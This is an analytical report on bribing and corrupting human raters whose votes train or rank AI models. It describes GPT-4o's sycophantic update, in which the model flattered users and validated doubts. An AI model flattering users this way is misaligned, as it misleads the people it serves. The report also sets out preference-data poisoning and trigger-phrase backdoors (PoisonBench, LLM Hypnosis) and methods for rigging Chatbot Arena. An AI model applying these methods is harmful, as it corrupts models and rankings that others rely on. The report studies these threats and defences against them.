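A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. This is stricter than secrecy. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, a developer's account of an experimental system, describes encrypted ballots that the public can't read. But voters can save the random numbers used in the encryption and reveal them later to prove how they voted.

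Without receipts, buyers and sellers have little reason to trust each other. A rater who is paid first can keep the money and choose A anyway, while a rater who is promised payment later can't show that they earned it. An automatic contract doesn't help, because it can't check the vote either. If 100 raters take $5 each and only 30 keep their word, the buyer pays almost $17 for each vote they get. The P + epsilon bribe also fails, because it requires the buyer to know who voted for B.

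### How MACI cancels a vote

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) tries to make votes on a public blockchain receipt-free. Buterin proposed it in 2019, in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. It relies on a coordinator, who counts the votes:

1. Each voter registers a public key and keeps the matching private key, which they use to sign messages.
2. To vote, they sign their choice, encrypt it so that only the coordinator can read it, and publish it.
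3. They can also send an encrypted message that replaces their key. After that, votes signed with the old key don't count.
4. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, ignores invalid ones and publishes the totals. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check the count without seeing individual votes.

Suppose a rater secretly changes keys, then signs a vote for B with the old key and shows it to the buyer. The buyer can confirm that the vote is on the blockchain but not that it counts. The rater then votes for A with the new key.

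Developers at Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE) built a slightly different version, which processes messages from last to first and lets voters cancel their earlier votes with a message at the end (ctrlc03, 2025, *MACI research problems*).

Buyers will pay less for a vote that might not count, but they won't always refuse to pay. One reply to Buterin's proposal describes a case where a buyer can deduce that at least one of two votes is real. The buyer can then offer each seller half the usual price and get at least one real vote for the usual price of one. Another reply suggests that voting software could automatically change everyone's key at the start, which would make such deductions much harder.

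All of this depends on the coordinator being honest. According to ctrlc03, the coordinator can read every vote, and so could tell a buyer which raters kept their word. The coordinator can also refuse to publish a result, but the proofs prevent them from leaving out votes or announcing a false total. PSE has considered dividing the decryption key among several people, who would all have to collude to read the votes. Giving each of them a complete key would make it more likely that a result is published, but then any one of them could help a buyer.

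PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* compares 12 voting systems and rates only four as fully receipt-free. PSE wrote the report with Shutter, and both develop voting systems, so both were rating their own products. Of the four, only MACI and a system called SIV had a high maturity rating, and both depend on an authority that could reveal to a buyer which votes had changed. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting* reports that MACI's code repository was archived on 19 August 2026, so MACI may also get no further updates.

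### What the results can give away

Even when votes are secret, a buyer can pay raters if the result goes the buyer's way. Suppose a buyer promises everyone on a panel $20 if B wins, and each of the other raters has a 40% chance of choosing B. On a panel of five, one rater's vote decides the result 35% of the time, so choosing B is worth about $7 to them. Among 101 raters, one vote decides the result only about 1% of the time, so choosing B is worth about 21 cents. Secrecy therefore protects large groups better than small panels.

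The platform's own payments can also prove to a buyer how a rater voted. If the platform pays raters $1 for matching the majority and the payments are public, a rater who receives $1 after B wins must have voted for B. Paying one combined sum for hundreds of comparisons would hide most individual votes. A flat fee would reveal nothing about votes, but raters would no longer lose money by voting against the majority.

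Stake-weighted totals leak information too. Suppose three people hold 5, 11 and 23 tokens, and B receives 34. The holders of 11 and 23 tokens must have chosen B, because no other combination adds up to 34. If the three had equal votes, a two-to-one result wouldn't show which two had chosen B. MACI can count weighted votes, but the published total can still reveal how people voted even though the ballots are encrypted. A platform would have to round the totals or combine many people's votes in each one.

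### Reppo's claim about bribery

Reppo's *Privacy, Security & Commit-Reveal Mechanism* claims that sealed votes "prevent bias, bribery, or vote manipulation". Sealing stops others from copying a vote while voting is open, but it doesn't prevent bribery, because voters reveal their votes after the deadline. A buyer can wait for the reveal, check how the person voted, and then pay.

A voter can even prove their choice before the deadline by showing the buyer the vote and the secret number sealed with it. The buyer can compute the hash and compare it with the one on the blockchain. If they match, the buyer knows the voter can't switch, because Reppo doesn't let voters change a sealed vote. The voter could still refuse to open the vote, so a careful buyer would pay only after the voter opens it.

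Reppo also describes its votes as anonymous. That may protect a voter from strangers, but a seller can prove they own a wallet by signing a message with it, and the buyer can send the payment there.

Shutter has the same weakness. More than 850 DAOs have used its software to keep votes encrypted until voting ends, after which everyone can read them. PSE concludes that this effectively gives a buyer a receipt, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* describes the privacy as "only ephemeral".

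Sealing votes can still make bribery more expensive, because the buyer can't see how many votes they need. Suppose 100 raters are voting and A might get anywhere from 55 to 70 votes. A buyer who wants A to lose might need to switch only six votes if they could watch the count, but with sealed votes they would have to buy 21 to be safe. Reppo's description is undated and uses its older name for datanets, so the live network may no longer seal votes this way.

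### Locks and confiscation

Locking tokens mainly raises the cost of buying them. Someone who buys $200,000 worth of tokens for one vote and can't sell them for a month would lose $94,000 if the price fell by 47%, as REPPO's did in one 30-day period. But someone who rents votes avoids this loss, which is why Votium could flourish even though the holders it paid had locked their CVX for 16 weeks.

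Confiscation raises the price that sellers ask. If a rater has staked $1,000 and has a 1% chance of losing it for selling a vote, they should want at least $10 more. A participant in *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles* gives a similar formula for charity inspectors. An inspector's expected gain from a false report is

bribe − deposit × chance that someone proves the report false

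If that chance is 20%, deterring a $2,000 bribe requires a deposit of more than $10,000. The project's founder replied that a deposit of this size would exclude honest volunteers in poorer countries and leave inspections to wealthy people.

Nobody can prove a preference rating false, so even a huge deposit wouldn't deter a rater from selling one if the platform punished only false ratings. The platform would have to look for evidence of the sale, such as messages or payments. It could also pay raters for reporting offers, preferably more than the buyer offered.

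A payment alone would be weak evidence of bribery, because a rival could send an honest rater tokens with a message that made them look like a bribe. If the platform confiscated stakes on that basis, people could use false accusations to remove raters they disliked.

Buterin's original proposal for MACI deters voters from giving buyers their private keys. Each voter makes a deposit, and anyone who can sign a certain message with the voter's key can take it. A voter who gives a buyer the key therefore also gives them the deposit. The platform doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, because the signature proves that someone else has the key. However, a voter can still sell a vote without giving up the key.

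### Selling a vote through trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can remove even the need to share a key. It is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) used it to build a prototype "dark DAO", an organisation that secretly buys votes.

In their design, the hardware holds the seller's private key. The seller can still use their tokens, but the program lets the buyer cast the seller's vote in one agreed election. The seller gets paid, and outsiders can't tell the seller from any other voter. Joining and collecting one payment cost a seller about a third of a cent in fees at October 2023 prices.

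The buyer can trust this arrangement because the program prevents the seller from secretly changing the key or casting a different vote. The buyer never sees the key, so they can't take the deposit in Buterin's proposal. Buterin listed this kind of sale among the problems MACI doesn't solve. According to *Liquefaction* (2024), the standard definitions of resistance to coercion don't cover it either.

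Dark DAOs could also buy votes in systems that give each verified person one vote. Austgen and colleagues mention Worldcoin, whose iris scan shows that a real person opened the account but not who controls its key during a vote.

In 2023, Austgen and colleagues didn't consider dark DAOs a current threat. A few people held most of the voting power in the organisations they discussed, so a buyer could approach those people directly. A dark DAO would be more useful for buying votes from thousands of small holders, so it might suit an attack on a large, equally weighted pool of raters. Their prototype shows that such sales are possible, but not how often they happen. It also depends on secure hardware, and their security analysis leaves out attacks that extract information from the chip indirectly.

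The main proposed defence is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a voter could have seen their entire private key. A voter who has the whole key can use it outside the buyer's program, so the buyer can't rely on the purchase. In 2023, Austgen and colleagues thought phones might soon produce such proofs cheaply.

Buterin suggested checking in person that a voter knows their whole key. The voter splits the key into two numbers, puts them in separate envelopes and lets an inspector choose which one to open. Someone who doesn't know the whole key can prepare one correct envelope but not both, so they pass half the time. Ten checks would reduce their chance of passing to about one in a thousand, but few rating platforms could meet every rater in person.

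### Looking for voting blocs

When a platform can't see the deals themselves, it can look for people who vote alike. In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega and colleagues group token holders by their voting records and then measure how much of the stake each group holds. One version of their score depends only on the largest group:

score = −log₂(largest group's share of the stake)

A group with half of the stake gives a score of 1, and a group with all of it gives 0. They used a standard clustering method to sort holders into three groups, based on ten proposals at a time. These are some of the average scores:

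| | Average score | Equivalent share for the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% |

Fábrega and colleagues warn against comparing organisations directly, because their proposals differ. Changes within one organisation are more informative. At Uniswap, an informal first vote helps people reach agreement before a binding second vote. The average score fell from 0.78 in the first vote to 0.66 in the second, as expected if people had moved closer to agreement.

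However, a low score isn't evidence of bribery. People may vote alike because they agree, need the same thing, follow the same leader or rarely vote. The method could also miss raters who sell only their ratings of one company's products. A platform could instead compare how raters group on that company's products with how they group on other items, and investigate those who agree only on the company's products.

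Fábrega and colleagues were also helping Optimism, which funds software projects, plan a test of random selection. The test would compare 100 voters drawn at random with 100 chosen through a network of trusted members, and measure which group's votes were less alike. The results were pending when their paper appeared in August 2025.

### What secrecy costs

Looking for blocs requires individual voting records, which a receipt-free system hides from the public. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, argues that a system can keep ballots secret and still let people verify the result. But this verification shows only that the count is correct. Someone auditing training data also wants to know whether certain raters were careless, copied each other or favoured one company.

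A developer can fit a reward model using only the totals for each pair, because 60 equally weighted votes for A have the same effect whoever cast them. But without individual records, the developer can't give accurate raters more weight or remove the ratings of someone who later admits to selling votes.

A central operator can provide many of the same protections with an ordinary database. It can assign pairs at random, pay flat fees, keep individual ratings private and let raters revise their answers until a batch closes. A screenshot would then prove little, because the rater could change the answer afterwards. The operator could also let raters recover their accounts after an identity check, so a buyer who took control of an account would risk losing it. On a blockchain, there is usually no one who can reset a key.

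This requires trust in the operator, but MACI users also have to trust the coordinator not to help buyers. MACI does prevent the coordinator from falsifying the count. That matters if contributors compete for a $500 prize and suspect the platform of favouring its friends, but much less if a developer is collecting ratings for its own model and has no reason to falsify the count.

An employee of the operator could still sell the list of who will rate what, or change ratings in the database. The operator can limit this by restricting access and logging every change. It can also publish a hash of each day's records and let an outside auditor inspect a sample in confidence. The auditor could then detect later changes without making anyone's ratings public, although an employee could still alter a rating before the operator published the hash.

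## How far bought ratings move the trained model

Even a well-designed platform will let some bought ratings through. A small number can change the model a lot if few honest raters have judged similar answers. Training can also turn a slight preference in the ratings for one kind of answer into a strong tendency to produce it.

### From a switched vote to a different answer

In the 60-to-40 example, the reward model scores answer A higher than B by ln(60/40) = 0.41 points. If a buyer gets 11 of the 100 equal raters to switch from A to B, A's lead becomes ln(49/51) = −0.04. If the buyer instead gets a holder of 30% of the stake to switch, A's lead becomes ln(30/70) = −0.85. Both purchases put B ahead, but the second changes the gap almost three times as much.

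Training then turns A's lead into behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty for drifting. With β as the strength of the penalty, it gives

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(A's lead ÷ β)

Suppose the policy was equally likely to write A or B before this training:

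| | A's lead | Chance of A if β = 1 | Chance of A if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 equal raters switch | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 11 equal raters switch | −0.04 | 49% | 40% |
| The 30% holder switches | −0.85 | 30% | 0.02% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the split among the raters, and a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, exaggerates it. A buyer can therefore change the model's output without reversing the vote. If five equally weighted raters switch from A to B, A's lead shrinks from 60–40 to 55–45, but at β = 0.1 the policy writes B 12% of the time instead of 2%. The cost to flip a round can therefore overstate what a buyer must spend to influence a model.

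Some developers instead have the language model write several answers and show the user only the one that the reward model scores highest. If the choice is between A and B, the user sees B whether its score is higher by 0.04 or by 0.85.

These are idealised figures. As Shapira and colleagues point out, real reward models learn from limited data, and real training only approximates the formula.

### Why honest ratings elsewhere may not help

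Suppose a reward model adds w points to any answer that recommends a certain accounting program. It can learn w only from comparisons in which one answer recommends the program and the other doesn't. If 1,000 honest ratings of such pairs split evenly, w is zero. If a buyer adds 200 ratings favouring the program, the split becomes 700 to 500 and w becomes ln(700/500) ≈ 0.34.

The reward model now adds 0.34 points to every answer that recommends the program, including answers to questions nobody rated. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a recommendation by 29. A policy that used to recommend the program in 5% of relevant answers would now do so in 60%.

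A million honest ratings of poems and history answers would leave w unchanged, because neither answer in those pairs mentions the program. Another 10,000 honest ratings of accounting answers, split evenly, would reduce w to 0.04. To dilute bought ratings, a developer therefore needs more honest ratings of the same kind of answer.

In a real reward model, no single number represents one product. Unrelated ratings can have some effect, for example if honest raters dislike anything that sounds like an advertisement, but they may not cancel the bought preference.

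### What random mistakes do

Most experiments on bad ratings reverse some ratings at random, which shifts the result less than buying the same share would. If 10% of ratings in the 60-to-40 example are reversed at random, the split becomes 58 to 42 and A's lead falls from 0.41 to 0.32. If a buyer controls a random 10% of the raters and all of them choose B, the split becomes 54 to 46 and the lead falls to 0.16. Random reversals must affect more than half of the ratings to put B ahead, while a buyer needs only a little over a sixth of the raters.

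Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped some of the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset and trained two reward models on it. The preferred answer's average score lead over the rejected one halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the 86-million-parameter model, and about 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model.

The damage barely showed on the usual accuracy test, where swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing one at random, yet the damaged reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

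The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads almost destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. This is a problem for schemes that pay raters to agree, because close comparisons are also where a rater loses least by taking a bribe.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder effect. When half of the training labels were arbitrary, a reward model's average score on a standard test fell from 84% to 76%. This is compatible with Wu's results. Reversing half of the labels leaves no information, but replacing half with arbitrary ones leaves the other half intact, and some of the arbitrary labels are right by chance.

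Raters may not notice changes to their ratings. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices, but in 200 cases swapped in the rejected answer before asking for the explanation. The raters noticed only 9% of these swaps. A developer who suspects an employee of altering the records can't rely on raters to spot the changes.

### Small shares aimed at one behaviour

A much smaller share of bad data can be enough when all of it pushes the model in the same direction. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two results from 2024. In one, researchers planted a hidden harmful behaviour in models trained with DPO by adding 0.5% bad preference data. In the other, they manipulated models by reversing a carefully chosen 0.3% of the labels.

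In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset to try to make 22 models mention a chosen company or political topic whenever a question contained a certain phrase. Across four topics, mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in one model and 82 points in another. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the change.

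The effect grew quickly with the share of altered data. Fu and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that Llama-3-8B would mention Tesla in about 0.06% of answers with almost no altered data, 0.25% with 1%, and 4.5% with 3%. The first percentage point does little in this case, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially.

Fu and colleagues could both rewrite answers and choose which one won. Someone who only pays raters has less control, but on Reppo one person could publish submissions and pay for votes on them.

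In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied users who can only ask a model questions and vote on its answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary and hostile votes. With 200 hostile votes among 2,000, the model accepted false claims about made-up things in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the method, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

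The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no hostile votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile votes all push the model the same way, while the ordinary ones are mostly about other things. At $5 each, 100 votes would cost $500.

The model was harder to change when it wrote its own answers. It usually returned to what it had known, and even 5,000 hostile votes in a dataset of 10,000 produced false claims in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's programs with 200 hostile votes among 2,000.

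Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to teach it a new fact. A company's attempt to make a model favor one well-known accounting program over another is probably closer to the insecure-code case, because the model already has information about both programs.

The training method may matter too. Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones when they train with DPO, though they describe these as comparable to their main results.

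Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 bad documents were enough to make any of them write gibberish after a secret phrase. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models.

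But these were documents and example answers, not ratings, and ordinary text contains nothing about what should follow a secret phrase. Honest raters often contradict a bought preference for an accounting program, so getting the model to adopt that preference could take far more than 250 ratings.

Theory doesn't give a single threshold either. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add a large amount of new preference data to mislead a model. It also cites newer work in which reversing a small, well-chosen set of existing ratings was enough.

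### Training that allows for bad ratings

If a developer knows what fraction ε of ratings are reversed at random, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed ratings from the training loss. For a single pair, this amounts to replacing A's observed share of the votes with

(observed share − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

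If 10% of ratings are reversed and A gets 58%, the corrected share is 0.48/0.80 = 60%, which is what A would get if no ratings were reversed. The formula divides by zero when half the ratings are reversed (ε = 50%), because the ratings then carry no information.

The same correction makes some purchases more effective. After the 30% holder switches to B, A's share is 30%. A developer who assumes 10% random errors corrects that share to 25%, which raises B's lead from 0.85 to 1.10. This happens because the formula counts some of the minority's votes as mistakes, even though the minority here is honest.

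In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on altered data made a model less helpful or less harmless when a question contained a certain phrase. Robust DPO hardly reduced the average drop, which was 28.6 points compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. IPO, another training method, reduced it to 22.7.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that looks for reversed ratings during training and corrects them. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, a reversed rating got a higher suspicion score than an unmodified one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also tended to give higher suspicion scores to unmodified ratings that conflicted with an independent reward model, so it may treat some honest minority opinions as errors.

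Other methods are designed for an attacker who can choose which ratings to corrupt. They assume a maximum amount of corruption and prove a bound on how much worse it can make the trained policy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in earlier RLHF work this bound grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction. Raising that fraction from 1% to 4% therefore doubles the bound.

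*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning from new comparisons. The paper's bound on the system's total loss has two main parts, one that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and one that grows in proportion to the number of reversed ratings. The bound on the average loss per comparison therefore shrinks towards zero over time if a buyer reverses 100 ratings and then stops, but not if the buyer keeps reversing 10% of all ratings.

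Under stake weighting, developers must count the corrupted fraction by weight:

ε = weight of the bought ratings ÷ weight of all ratings

If 100 people rate a pair and one of them holds 30% of the stake, that person has 30% of the weight. A developer who expects at most five raters to sell might choose a method that tolerates 5% corruption, but its guarantee no longer applies if the large holder is one of the five. Conversely, 40 bought raters who together hold 1% of the stake corrupt only 1% of the weight. A method that tolerates 10% corruption can't protect a pool in which someone with more than 10% of the weight is willing to sell.

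A buyer with a small share of all ratings can also have a large share of the ratings on one topic. Suppose a dataset contains a million equally weighted ratings, and a buyer has paid for 500 of them, all about accounting software. That is 0.05% of the dataset, but if only 1,000 ratings concern accounting software, the buyer controls half of those. The model's advice on accounting software could then be badly wrong even if a guarantee about its average performance still held.

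### Raters who misreport to steer the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who misreport their preferences to steer the model. Each of k raters judges n fixed pairs of answers. How much a rater truly likes an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and detail, and the developer wants the policy that raters like most on average. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report.

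Some existing methods estimate each rater's feature weights and add them up. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about detail:

| | Brevity | Detail | Total liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings, A wins. But if the first rater claims to dislike detail as much as the second likes it, their reports on detail cancel out and B wins on brevity alone. The first rater's liking for the winner rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater gets nothing.

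The damage can be much greater. Suppose nine raters each get 1 point from answer A and nothing from B, while a tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. Only B contains emojis, which nobody cares about. If the tenth rater pretends that emojis are worth 10 points, B beats A by 10 to 9, and the real total falls from 9 points to 0.01. The tenth rater's true gain could be even smaller, so there is no limit to how many times worse the result can be. The lie works only if the method lets one person claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

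Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best possible average liking. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem that one voter must decide everything if there are at least three possible results and no voter can ever gain by lying. If the rule can use chance, it can also pick the deciding voter at random or choose between two fixed options.

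Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, but all like the same other answer almost as much. Using the favourite of a randomly chosen rater pleases one person, while the shared second choice would please nearly everyone, so the random method is about ten times worse. A majority vote is already strategyproof when there are only two answers, and the problem arises because a model has many to choose from.

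To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues make extra assumptions and use medians:

1. The developer estimates each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. They calculate how far each estimate might be off.
3. For each feature, they take the median weight across raters.
4. They choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the data allow.

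If five raters give an emoji weights of −1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the last rater gives 1,000 instead of 3, the median is still 2, but the average rises from 1.4 to about 201.

Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the rated pairs cover the model's possible answers, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features. A rater's possible gain from lying also shrinks as n grows. To approach the best policy, the developer needs many raters and a very large number of comparisons from each. With 10 features and 100 raters, the second term falls to 0.1 only when each person has rated 10 million pairs. The missing constants could change that figure a lot, but doubling the number of raters still means that each must rate four times as many pairs.

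The method also assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer shorter without removing detail. The median approaches the average only if opinions are spread evenly around the average. In the earlier screen-reader example, the median matches the slight preference of the 60 people however many people rate, even though the other layout is liked more on average.

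*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also criticizes medians for not giving full weight to the most accurate rater, even when everyone is honest. The resulting loss doesn't disappear over time.

### What stake would change

These claims are inferred from Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, which doesn't consider stakes. With a stake-weighted median, a rater with more than half of the stake would set every feature's weight alone. The 30% holder would need support from raters with just over another 20% of the stake.

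The pool would also behave as if it had fewer raters. If one person holds 30% of the stake and 70 others hold 1% each, their combined preferences are about as reliable as those of 10 equally weighted raters, since 1/(0.3² + 70 × 0.01²) ≈ 10.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training, which pools everyone's ratings, affects people as if the model answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. A rater's chance of being picked is their share of the ratings on that question. The result assumes that preferences are linear and that users ask the same mix of questions that raters saw. If ratings were weighted by stake, a rater holding 30% of the stake would in effect decide 30% of the answers.

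In this model, a rater gains nothing by voting against their real preference, because each comparison is a simple vote that nobody can exaggerate. This holds only if the weight of a rater's vote doesn't depend on what raters report. A platform that pays voters for agreeing and lets them stake their earnings breaks this condition. The result also assumes that the trained model gives answers in proportion to the votes, so it may fail if a developer trains hard towards the highest score.

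Like the proofs for peer prediction, strategyproofness fails once a bribe exceeds what the rater would lose by lying.

### When ChatGPT learned from its users' votes

In the clearest public case of user votes affecting a deployed model, the votes were not bought. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

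According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while user votes score flattery 2 points above the correction. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and votes have 10%, the correction leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

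OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the update. Those users were a poor check because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing people like them. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

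Shapira and colleagues found a similar tendency in public reward models. They used questions in which the user suggests something false, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

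They suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will prefer the answer that confirms it.

On 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer who discovers months later that raters sold their votes may find it harder to undo the effects, since several newer models could already have been trained on those votes.

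## Equally weighted rater pools and how they are corrupted

Giving every rater one vote stops a single rich holder from deciding a result, but people can corrupt equally weighted pools too. The method depends on whether a developer hires the raters, a website lets anyone vote, or a formula measures agreement among volunteers.

### Hired raters

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI tested candidates on ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, and favoured those who agreed with its own researchers. Even after this screening, two raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

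If all pairs of answers were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on each pair. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, two honest raters agree only 52% of the time. A vendor therefore can't conclude much from a few disagreements, which protects both honest raters with unusual tastes and raters who sell an occasional verdict.

Hired raters who sell a verdict risk losing their future wages. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) reports starting pay of $16 an hour for general raters at one of Google's contractors and $21 for those with specialist knowledge. Suppose a rater on $16 an hour expects another 200 hours of work, worth $3,200. If selling a verdict carries a 5% chance of dismissal, the bribe has to exceed the expected loss of $160. With only 40 hours of work left, that threshold falls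 to $32. Short contracts therefore make raters cheaper to bribe at the same hourly pay.

Low pay and tight deadlines also encourage careless work. One rater told The Guardian that the time allowed for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal documents, that a Scale AI project for Google was supposed to use experts, but contributors had flooded it with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text.

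Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were buying and selling accounts for this kind of work in Facebook groups. As with the rented logins described earlier, the person doing the rating is not the one who passed the vendor's test.

AI can also do the rating work unnoticed. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated survey respondents. Westwood also calculated that adding 10 to 52 AI responses would have changed who led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. At about five cents each, 52 responses would cost about $2.60. Rating vendors know more about their workers than most survey companies do, but a vetted rater can still leave the work to an AI agent.

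None of these cases shows a hired rater taking a bribe for a particular verdict. Most of the people involved seem to have wanted the wage. But vendors rarely publish their investigations, so the lack of known bribes is weak evidence that bribery is rare.

### Rigging Chatbot Arena

The best-studied open pool is Arena, the site whose votes Driss and colleagues reweighted. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., under the name LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). It has been called Arena since 28 January 2026 (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Arena (AI platform)*). Investors valued it at $1.7 billion that month (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026), and Arena then claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

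A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. In its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows it to share conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, to help improve those models. A rigged vote could therefore influence a company's training as well as the ranking.

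To favour one model, someone rigging the votes has to recognise its answers while its name is hidden. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that this is easy. They asked 22 models the same questions many times and trained a simple program to tell them apart by the words they used. With well-chosen questions, the program recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

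They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard, using about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever the program recognised it and otherwise abstained:

| Change in the target's rank | Rigged votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the questions were wasted because the target model rarely came up. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use comparisons that didn't include the target. If the target is just behind a rival, and the rival is compared with a third model, a vote for the third model lowers the rival's score, so the target may overtake the rival without having taken part.

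In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about four places if the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target model, and by about ten if the attacker voted in every comparison. They count every question as a vote, so the 20,000 should be compared with Huang and colleagues' 45,000 questions, not their 696 votes. Most of the models they promoted were in the middle or lower part of the table, where it is easier to gain a few places.

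Neither team changed the real rankings, but Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the live site's bot protection by sending it 100 automated questions in October 2024. They concluded that a program could easily get past it. In a separate simulation with 55,000 votes, they found that rankings changed substantially if 10% of the votes came from an attacker.

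Close rankings make manipulation easier. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research from MIT and IBM in which removing two ratings, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. This shows how little can separate the top two models, although the researchers searched for the most influential ratings and a rigger can't delete other people's votes.

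### Which defences worked

Huang and colleagues estimate that without any defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the target. Defences add two other costs:

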